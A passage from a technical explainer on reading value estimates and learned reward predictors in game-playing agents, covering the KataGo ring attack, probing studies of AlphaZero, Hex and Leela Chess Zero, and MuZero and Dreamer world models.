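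People can use the attack too. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start. The weakness was still in the news when 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, covered the champion Ke Jie's claim that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones. Ke had once said that he wouldn't feel confident against such a program even with a three-stone head start.

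### Testing a critic with invented situations

To find out whether a critic assigns high value to the coin or the wall, researchers have to separate them. If the two always appeared together in training, any situation that separates them is unfamiliar to the critic, so the test examines its estimates where they are least reliable. Unlike an agent that learns by acting, a critic being tested is never updated to correct its errors.

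Searching for the situation that a critic rates highest makes this worse. Suppose a researcher generates 1,000 scenes that are all worth 0, and the critic's errors are again independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. By the earlier formula, the highest-rated scene has an expected estimate of 999/1,001, or almost 1. The researcher might conclude that the agent strongly likes that scene, when it is only the scene with the largest overestimate. Scoring it again with a separately trained critic would help, for the same reason that double Q-learning does, provided the two critics make different mistakes.

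The most direct check is to start the agent in the invented situation many times and average the discounted return it earns. If the critic predicts 9 in front of a wall with no coin and the agent earns 0, the prediction is wrong. This check only works if the environment can run the situation. An experimenter who only edits the image, as in the Crafter study, may create a scene that the game could never produce, so there is no true return to compare with the prediction.

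An agent has a misplaced preference if it would still choose the wrong outcome when it could foresee the consequences correctly. A wrong prediction alone isn't enough to establish this. KataGo's problem seems to be bad prediction. Its value estimate collapses when the capture is close, so the network rates losing the ring as bad. It also loses less often with more search, which gives it better information about what will happen. Neither should happen if it had learned to prefer losing the ring.

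Researchers can apply the same checks to other agents. They can move an agent step by step towards the outcome and see whether its estimate becomes more accurate once the consequences are visible. If the agent plans, they can make its lookahead longer or more accurate and see whether its choice changes. Retraining is less informative because new rewards can either correct a prediction or replace a preference. Training on ring positions made KataGo defend against the original attack, but training with the coin in varied places also changed what CoinRun agents pursued.

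These checks are sometimes inconclusive. A basic Q-learning agent has no forecast of consequences apart from its action values. If it overrates the wall and walks to it, "it expects reward there" and "it prefers the wall" are two descriptions of the same numbers. With PPO, correcting the critic's prediction can't show why the policy went to the wall, so researchers have to test the policy's behaviour separately.

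Uncertainty estimates can help identify unreliable readings. Suppose five critics, trained from different random starting points, give values between 7.9 and 8.3 for an ordinary scene with a coin, and between −4 and 9 for an invented one. The average for the invented scene is very weak evidence of what the agent values. KataGo's 99% is a forecast of the result, not an estimate of how uncertain that forecast is. A forecast of 50% could come from a familiar, balanced position or from one that the network can't evaluate.

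Agreement between critics is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the coin always lay by the wall during training, five critics could all learn to respond to the wall and still agree when the coin is gone. Different Go programs can also share a mistake. The adversary trained only against KataGo loses to amateurs, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players have since beaten both with the ring attack. An ensemble of such networks might well agree that a ring of stones was safe when it was about to be captured.

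## Human concepts in chess and Go value networks

Value estimates are easier to interpret in board games because we know what training rewarded. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and its only reward was the result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Over centuries, chess players have also named the things that help them win, such as having more pieces or a safe king. Researchers can therefore check which of these affect a value estimate, and whether the program pursues any of them when they don't lead to a win.

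### Probing AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, leaving out the tree search. The network takes in the current position and the seven before it, passes them through 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, and ends in a policy head and a value head. The researchers examined checkpoints, or copies of the network saved during its million steps of training.

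The researchers defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. "Has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, while mobility returns a score for how freely the pieces can move. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose hand-written evaluation adds up such scores. They wrote another 116 themselves.

For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe to as many as 100,000 positions from human games. For a numerical concept with value $c_n$ in position $n$, the probe minimises

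$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (w \cdot z_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda\,(\lVert w \rVert_1 + |b|)$$

where $z_n$ is the layer's activations. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. The score is $r^2$ on new positions, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. One control fitted the same probe to the raw board input, to show what the network's own computation added. Another used random numbers as targets.

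From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe after 10 layers could predict Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75. The $r^2$ was very low early in training, began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps, and levelled off at 128,000. Many other concepts started to become more predictable at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate from layer to layer throughout the network, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead without any search.

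In well-trained networks, the probes for other concepts, such as threats, material and imbalance (a Stockfish score for combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops), did best at an early layer and much worse later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or converts it into a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who probed only the last layer before the value head might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use information about threats.

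Part of the probe's error seems to reflect a real difference between Stockfish's and AlphaZero's evaluations. The researchers examined the worst 0.05% of the probe's predictions of Stockfish's total score, using layer 10 of the final network. In 12 of these positions the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The likely reason is that Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange of pieces is over, so its evaluation of a position halfway through doesn't have to allow for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does have to allow for it. Twelve positions is a small sample, but this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the researchers tried.

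### Predicting the value estimate from concepts

Probes show what information the layers contain, but not how it relates to the value estimate. For that, McGrath and colleagues worked from the other end and tried to predict the value head's output $v$ from the concepts alone:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

Here $c$ is a list of concept values for the position, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, as the last step of the value head does. They fitted the weights separately for each checkpoint, minimising the average absolute error on 100,000 positions, and tested them on 30,000 others. They avoided squared error because it made the piece weights systematically too low.

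In the first version, the inputs were the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and every position had at least one nonzero difference. With a rook weight of 0.5, for example, the predicted value would be 0.46 for a side one rook ahead and 0.76 for a side two rooks ahead. After 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine, so AlphaZero had learned something equivalent to these values from wins and losses.

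The second version used six of Stockfish's scores, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material gained weight first, at about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility gained weight from 32,000 steps onwards. Space, which measures control of the centre, gained weight late and its weight stayed low. Imbalance had a small negative weight that made almost no difference.

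Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, saw a similar order in how AlphaZero played. Before seeing these results, he studied 100 games from each of three matches between checkpoints. In his view, the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material in complicated exchanges. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks on its king by the 64,000-step version. The 128,000-step version was much better at telling which attacks would succeed.

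AlphaZero's reward stayed the same throughout training, but these weights changed a great deal. Someone who had only the weights from around 20,000 steps might conclude that training rewarded capturing pieces, or, from the later weights, that it rewarded a mixture of material, mobility and king safety. Both would be wrong, because the weights reflect what the network had learned about predicting wins.

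Individual weights are also hard to interpret. A side with more pieces usually has more mobility and makes more threats, so the regression could shift weight among these concepts and predict almost as well. The same problem arose with coins and walls in Hilton's CoinRun agent. The regression also doesn't use the network's internals, so a large weight on mobility doesn't show that the network calculates mobility.

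### Testing whether AlphaZero uses a concept in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of behaviour to study an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Experienced players recognise useful patterns such as the bridge, where two pieces have two empty cells between them and either cell would connect them. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other.

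The researchers probed each layer for nine such concepts, using 2,500 artificial boards per concept. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They also built 100 test positions for each useful pattern. In the bridge test, the opponent attacks one of the two cells, and the agent wins if it fills the other and loses otherwise.

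By the end of training, the agent could use all the useful patterns to win. But in 25% of the tests it still wasted a move on a dead cell, which can't affect the result whoever fills it. Dead cells were also harder to detect with the probes than the useful patterns were. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move if it doesn't change who wins. If so, the mistake is consistent with an agent that values only winning, while a human player might also value winning efficiently.

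The agent's behaviour began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The tree search found the winning moves first, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices. Because part of a program's ability comes from the search, it can act on a concept before a probe can detect that concept in its network.

This study still doesn't show that the agent wins because of the information the probes detect, since nobody altered that information to see what happened. In every test of the useful patterns, the opponent was also about to complete a winning chain, so an agent that had learned only to interrupt such chains might pass many of the tests. The pass rates did differ between patterns, but only slightly.

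### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

All of these concepts came from people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players might not have. They started from the fact that AlphaZero's search settles on one line of play and rejects others, and assumed that some concept explains the choice. For a given position, they looked for a vector $v$ that satisfies

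$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

where $z_t^+$ is the network's activations at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ is its activations at the same step of a rejected one. If the chosen line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

A vector that only encoded "AlphaZero is winning" could also pass this test, because the search favours lines with high value estimates. The next step makes such a vector less likely to survive. The researchers took an earlier checkpoint that rarely chose the same moves as AlphaZero in positions where the concept mattered. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A general "winning" vector would apply to almost any position, so training on its positions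 should help no more than training on random ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further check removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only vectors that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether such vectors affect AlphaZero's choices. They grouped puzzles by familiar strategic themes, found a vector for each theme, and pushed the activations towards it. This could raise the share of puzzles that the policy solved, and vectors that identified their theme more accurately helped more. The result is causal evidence that human concepts affect the policy, but it doesn't show that the new concepts affect the value estimate.

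Four grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a second set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

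Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle, the second set may have been easier, and there was no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The result is encouraging but weak evidence about any one concept.

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's position. The grandmaster chose a more natural bishop move. In one line AlphaZero considered, the weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles for this concept and two in the second four.

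The queen sacrifice also helps to show whether AlphaZero pursues material for its own sake. An agent that did would not plan to exchange its queen, the most valuable piece by the conventional count, for two lesser pieces. A sacrifice separates material from winning, much as moving the coin in CoinRun separates the coin from the end of the level, and here AlphaZero chooses winning. Schut and colleagues describe the result of the game as the terminal goal of every plan, and things like capturing a particular piece as instrumental goals that depend on the position. Material can therefore have a large weight in the value estimate and still be only a means to winning.

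### Features inside Leela Chess Zero

Much of the recent work uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained the same way as AlphaZero. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of positions, one from a good line of play and one from a worse line. Some hand-picked features seemed to respond to safe squares for the king or to threats by a rook. But a linear probe that used the features to tell good lines from worse ones had an F1 score of only 0.578 (F1 combines precision and recall), where guessing would give about 0.5. The features may describe real aspects of a position without explaining why Leela prefers one line to another.

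Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, approximated every layer of a Leela network with sparse features, including the attention layers that move information between squares. Two features in a late layer track the value estimate. The "high value" feature tends to be active across the board when the estimate is above 0.8, and the "low value" feature when it is below −0.8. When the "high value" feature was active, the estimate was above 0.8 in 89.9% of cases, but the feature was active in only 41.6% of the cases where the estimate was that high. The corresponding figures for the "low value" feature were 83.1% and 77.7%.

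A researcher could therefore read a rough value estimate from Leela's features without using the value head, but this doesn't show that the policy uses those features.

Lin and colleagues tested how other features affect the choice of move. In one position, White can give checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen. Leela's policy gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. The researchers took a feature that marks squares defended by the enemy rook and copied it onto the mating square, which lowered the probability of the checkmate to 9.3%. Switching off a feature that detects White's pawn in front of its king raised the probability to 90.6%, and removing that pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. This agreement is good evidence that the researchers understood what the pawn feature does in this position.

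They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of Leela's two top-ranked moves in many positions. On average, only about 7% of all the features in the two sets appeared in both. Leela seems to evaluate rival moves largely through separate features, so explaining why it ranks one move highly may reveal little about why it ranks another lower.

### When caution overrides a winning move

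*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 chess puzzles in which some middle layer of Leela's network favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. The paper uses the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and converts a middle layer's activations directly into move probabilities. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the final output favoured a quiet move instead.

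Jenner and colleagues had previously shown that Leela's network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. Sandmann and colleagues found that this look-ahead had not failed in the puzzles the network got wrong. A probe could predict the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. They also cut a single attention connection that carries information about that later move back to the current one. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this affected the correct move more than cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same attention head.

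The last layers, however, shifted the policy towards safer play. To test whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers steered the activations in the second-to-last layer so that the policy put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On the separate, more general set of puzzles used to choose the steering strength, the steered network solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. Random steering helped much less. The steering may partly work by favouring captures and checks in general, because concepts more closely tied to such moves tended to have somewhat larger effects.

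Safety is a proxy for winning here, since a safe move helps a strong player win in most games, but puzzles often require a risky one. Leela's training method doesn't favor caution in these positions. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, the search spent an average of 93.1% of its simulations on the correct move. Given enough search, the complete program also plays that move. Looking further ahead changes the choice, as with KataGo's lost rings, so the error looks like a habit applied in the wrong positions rather than a preference for safety over winning.

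The value head did better than the policy, at least once the move had been played. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. Comparing these two estimates would nearly always have identified the better move, but the policy doesn't make that comparison when it runs without search. In CoinRun, by contrast, both the critic and the policy had learned the wrong thing.

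Before the move, the value head was much less optimistic. It gave an average chance of winning of 21.6% in these puzzles and 63.0% in the ones that the policy solved. Sandmann and colleagues compared this with the average value of the positions that could come next, weighted by the policy's probability for each move $m$:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m)$$

The result was 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. The policy gave the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and the chance of winning after it was about 76%, so that move contributed roughly 13 of the 23 percentage points.

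A low value estimate in these positions therefore fits a policy that will probably miss the win, even though the position is good. But the value head learned from games played with search, and a program that found the correct move 93% of the time would win about 70% of these positions. The estimate is about right for the policy alone but far too low for the complete program. The agreement with the policy is between averages, so it doesn't show that the network calculates value from the policy's chance of finding the win.

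### What researchers have found in Go networks

Lovering and colleagues mention a concurrent probing study of Go that supports some of the trends they found in Hex. Other work concerns ladders, long chases in which one player threatens to capture a group of stones at every move. A distant stone can decide who wins the chase, so a network has to carry information across much of the board. The developers of ELF OpenGo found that it only partly mastered ladders, despite its superhuman play. Haoxing Du studied how Leela Zero, another superhuman program, processes ladders. According to Sandmann and colleagues, that work also used the logit lens, but only to measure how far the predictions of different layers diverge.

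Repeating the value regression on a Go network would show how much the network's estimate depends on concepts such as whether a group of stones is safe. The attacks on KataGo suggest that the test would need to include positions where a rule of thumb for safety fails, such as a large ring of stones that is about to be captured.

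## Learned reward and value predictors in MuZero and Dreamer

AlphaZero and Leela look ahead by applying the rules of chess, so their networks don't need to predict what a move does to the board. An agent in a video game often has no such rules to apply, but it can learn a world model instead. A researcher can run that model to read the predicted reward for each imagined step.

MuZero searches through these imagined futures before each action, while Dreamer uses them only to train its policy.

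### How MuZero plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The first function, $h$, encodes the observations so far as a hidden state $s^0$, which is a list of numbers. In later states $s^k$, the superscript $k$ counts imagined steps. The second function, $g$, takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third, $f$, outputs a probability for each action and a value estimate. The model gets no new observations after the first encoding, so each imagined state depends on the one before.

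To train the functions, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes the start, and feeds the actions that the agent really took through $g$ for $K = 5$ steps. The loss compares the outputs with the record:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big[\ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\big]$$

The loss also includes a term, omitted here, that keeps the network's weights small. The reward target $u$ is the reward that the agent received. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the next few real rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state that follows them. The policy target $\pi$ comes from how often the search tried each action. The reward predictor is thus fitted directly to the rewards received in training, while the value and policy outputs are fitted partly to the search's results.

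MuZero's search works much like AlphaZero's. At every hidden state along the way, a simulation takes the action with the highest score:

$$\bar Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{N(s)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average return found through that action so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $P$ is the policy's probability for the action. $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the total for all actions. With $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, the last bracket stays close to 1.25 in a search of a few hundred simulations. When a simulation reaches a new state after $l$ steps, it estimates the return as

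$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

and adds this to the averages of the actions that led there.

Suppose the agent is three steps from a coin worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the model simulates two steps towards the coin. It predicts rewards of 0.2 and 0 for those steps, then a value of 9.5 for the state it reaches. The estimated return is 0.2 + 0 + 0.81 × 9.5 = 7.895, but the correct return is 8.1. Because the model predicts rewards and values separately, a researcher can see that the reward error raised the estimate by 0.2 and the value error lowered it by 0.405.

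The policy's probabilities strongly affect which futures MuZero's search explores. Suppose the policy gives walking a probability of 0.8 and standing still 0.2, and their rescaled average values are 1 and 0. After trying standing still once, the search doesn't return to it until it has run about 80 simulations, but MuZero runs only 50 per search in Atari games.

### Value equivalence

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to predict rewards, values and policies, and no term in its loss compares a hidden state with the environment's true state or observations. The network can therefore represent a situation in any way that helps it make those predictions.

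Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory for such models. It uses the Bellman update, which takes a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the situation, and replaces $v(s)$ with the expected reward plus the discounted value of $v$ one step later:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,]$$

A model is value equivalent to the environment for a chosen set of policies and functions if it gives the same updates as the environment for all of them. Suppose the corridor's walls change colour at random and the colour never affects the reward. A model that leaves out colour still gives the right update for every function that ignores colour. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this with classical model learning, which may also model irrelevant parts of the environment.

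The definition also doesn't constrain predictions about actions that the chosen policies never take. If the only policy in the set always walks right, a model can predict a reward of 1,000 for stepping left and still be value equivalent. Someone who found that prediction might read it as a strong desire to go left, when it could be an arbitrary number that training did nothing to correct.

### What the hidden states contain

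de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The hidden state had only four numbers, which they projected into three dimensions. Situations with similar value estimates lay close together. Some that had nearly the same position and speed but very different values lay far apart.

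MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so situations with similar values are also a few steps apart. The picture therefore can't show whether MuZero groups situations by value or by how few steps separate them.

De Vries and colleagues also traced one successful run through the hidden space in two ways, by encoding every real observation and by encoding only the first and imagining the later hidden states. The two paths occupied completely different regions, a result that recurred across experiments. The standard loss has no term that keeps the paths close. A probe trained to read value from encoded states may therefore fail on imagined ones, so it needs to be tested on both. To bring the paths closer, they proposed penalising the distance between them or training a decoder to reconstruct observations from hidden states.

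Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used a decoder to reconstruct boards and screens from MuZero's hidden states. In Go and Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, the decoded boards were accurate for a few predicted steps but blurry after 20. Atari screens were reconstructed less accurately, especially small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when the hidden state was computed directly from the real screen. The agent still averaged a score of about 359, so its hidden state presumably contained information about the ball that the decoder didn't recover.

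MuZero's search can also continue past the end of a game. In one Gomoku search, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the value estimates continued to favour Black, as they are trained to do. They stayed accurate for about 10 imagined steps beyond the end. A reader of such a rollout has to know where the real game would have stopped.

Guei and colleagues averaged the imagined values over 15 or 30 steps, much as the search does. This partly cancelled the errors in Go but made no real difference in Pong, apparently because the errors there kept the same sign. Larger searches improved play in both board games, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

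### How accurate the predicted rewards are

The most thorough test of MuZero's reward predictions comes from He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout, with no element of chance in any of the environments. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards that the environment gave with the rewards $\hat r$ that the model predicted:

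$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\,\right|$$

The value head plays no part in this measure.

The first evaluation used each agent's own behaviour, which produced the training data and should be the easiest case. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with length, up to the training horizon of 10 steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy they had learned from.

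He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to take it. In all three environments, less likely sequences had larger errors in their predicted reward. In the corridor, this would make the predicted reward fairly reliable for walking right but unreliable for turning back, which is often the case a researcher wants to know about when the coin has moved.

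The same problem appeared during training. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own checkpoint, and early models in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander made large errors about the better policies that came later. A search that relies on an early model may miss better play because the model predicts the wrong reward for that play.

He and colleagues tested how much this matters for planning by replacing the value network with random play inside the model and running the search with and without the policy's guidance. Without guidance, the search treated all actions as equally promising. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search in the real environment. With guidance, the search improved somewhat on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but never beat the policy in Breakout. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that guidance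 helps by keeping the search among actions whose rewards the model predicts more accurately.

These tests are harsher than normal play, where the complete program keeps its value network, and they cover only three fairly simple environments. Still, they give a reason to distrust a high predicted reward for something the agent almost never does.

### How little planning changes most finished agents

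If search rarely changes the policy's choice, MuZero's predicted rewards and values have little effect on what the finished agent does. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured this across eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated bodies, 9×9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It compared versions of MuZero that used the full search for different purposes, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the complete agent scores 100%.

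| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; it looks one step ahead to compute training targets | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a separate comparison that excluded Go, searching after training added 7.4 points. It helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that longer searches kept improving MuZero's play in Go, while its Atari scores levelled off at around 100 simulations and were already good with one, when the agent simply follows its policy. Editing a trained agent's value estimates should therefore change its play much more in Go than in most Atari games.

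Hamrick and colleagues also tested breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and tries every action in turn. They ran it in the true simulator, so only the value estimates could be wrong, and performance fell sharply. In Sokoban, where five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once, taking the action with the highest value was much worse than following the policy. This is probably because value estimates, like predicted rewards, are least accurate after actions that the policy rarely takes. In Leela's failed puzzles, by contrast, the value head was more accurate than the policy.

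### How Dreamer learns from predicted rewards

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained the third version of Dreamer on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for each. This version was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

Dreamer's hidden state combines a running memory with a description of the current scene. From this state, a reward predictor outputs the reward $\hat r_t$, a continuation predictor outputs the probability $\hat c_t$ that the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the input. When the model imagines, it predicts each new scene description from the running memory. The decoder makes Dreamer easier to inspect than MuZero because it can turn an imagined state into a picture. But as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains,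 the policy learns from the hidden states and never uses those pictures.

Training starts from a recorded situation and lets the actor choose actions inside the model, with a horizon of 16 steps. The actor and critic then learn from a return that mixes predictions over many horizons. Numbering the steps as in the corridor, it is

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\, \hat c_t\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, R_{t+1}\big]$$

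and at the end of the imagined stretch the critic's estimate stands in for the rest. With $\lambda = 0$, the return uses one predicted reward and then relies on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, it uses every predicted reward and needs the critic only at the end.

Suppose the corridor example has a discount factor of 0.9 and $\lambda = 0.95$. The critic outputs 0 everywhere at first. Hafner and colleagues start both the critic and the reward predictor at 0 because random initial predictions could be large and delay learning. Suppose also that the reward predictor has already learned to output 0, 0 and 10, and that the episode ends at the coin. The return is 10 on the last step, 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55 on the one before, and 7.31 on the first. The return on the first step is therefore most of the correct value, 8.1, before the critic has learned anything.

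If the continuation predictor wrongly gives a 50% chance that the episode ends after the first step, the imagined return drops to 3.66, even though every predicted reward is correct. A low imagined return can come from low predicted rewards or from a predicted early end, so a researcher should read both the reward and continuation predictions.

The actor's update makes each imagined action more likely in proportion to

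$$\frac{R_t - V(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}$$

where $S$ is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. A small bonus keeps its actions varied. Real rewards reach the actor only through the reward predictor and the critic. If the reward predictor outputs 10 for touching the end wall, the actor learns to go to the wall. Once the agent goes there in the real environment and gets nothing, the new data can correct the predictor.

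Dreamer's reward predictor is therefore good evidence about what shaped the policy, provided that the researcher reads a checkpoint from when the policy learned the behavior in question. By the end of training, the predictor may no longer make the errors that led to the policy's habits.

### Reading an imagined future

An imagined rollout can help show whether a high value estimate comes from the coin or the wall. Suppose the coin is now one step ahead, the end wall is still three steps away, and the level continues after the agent picks up the coin. A researcher encodes this scene, feeds in three steps to the right, and reads the predicted rewards.

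| What the reward predictor responds to | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The end wall | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Only a coin beside the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predicted timing of individual rewards can be off. In Pong, Guei and colleagues found regular spikes in the reward error because the predictions didn't line up with the steps on which points were scored. Adding up the predictions over a few neighbouring steps would make the reading less sensitive to these timing errors.

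Researchers can also simulate many action sequences in the learned model and examine those with the highest predicted returns. MuZero's search would tend to favour these sequences, and Dreamer's training would reinforce them. However, selecting the highest estimates also selects overestimates, and He and colleagues' results suggest that the worst errors will be in unusual sequences. It helps to check how likely the policy is to take each sequence, and to run those with the highest predicted returns in the real environment.

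An agent that always walks right could also produce the coin row in the table. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on all 16 Procgen games, including CoinRun, in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. On new levels, it did better than a similar Q-learning agent without a world model, and better still when it also learned to predict its observations or their encodings. These additions helped less when a robot arm faced tasks with new reward functions. The reward stayed largely the same in the new Procgen levels, so good scores there can't show whether the reward predictor and the policy have each learned to track the coin or its usual location. Moving the coin and comparing the predicted rewards with the agent's path would test both.

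### Reward errors and hallucinated scenes

A wrong predicted return can come from a wrong reward or a wrong scene. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separated the two. They proved that, in an environment without chance, the gap between a policy's imagined and real return is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

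Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next state. The constants $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the action can change with their inputs. At Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a reward error of 0.01 on every step can add up to 0.01 / 0.003, or about 3.3. Errors in the predicted state matter more where a small displacement changes the reward a lot, such as at the edge of a pit.

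The result requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$. With a discount factor so close to 1, this means similar situations can hardly ever move apart, which rules out many games. The bound held in all 525 numerical tests, but it was typically about 65 times larger than the real gap. The bound is more useful for identifying which errors matter than for predicting their size.

Timor and colleagues also showed that random reward errors that average zero don't bias a basic policy-gradient update. They add noise, which more rollouts reduce. Systematic errors can bias the update no matter how many rollouts the agent imagines. Dreamer's reward predictor will often make systematic errors, because it gives the same output each time it gets the same hidden state. If it overrates the wall, it will do so in every rollout that ends there.

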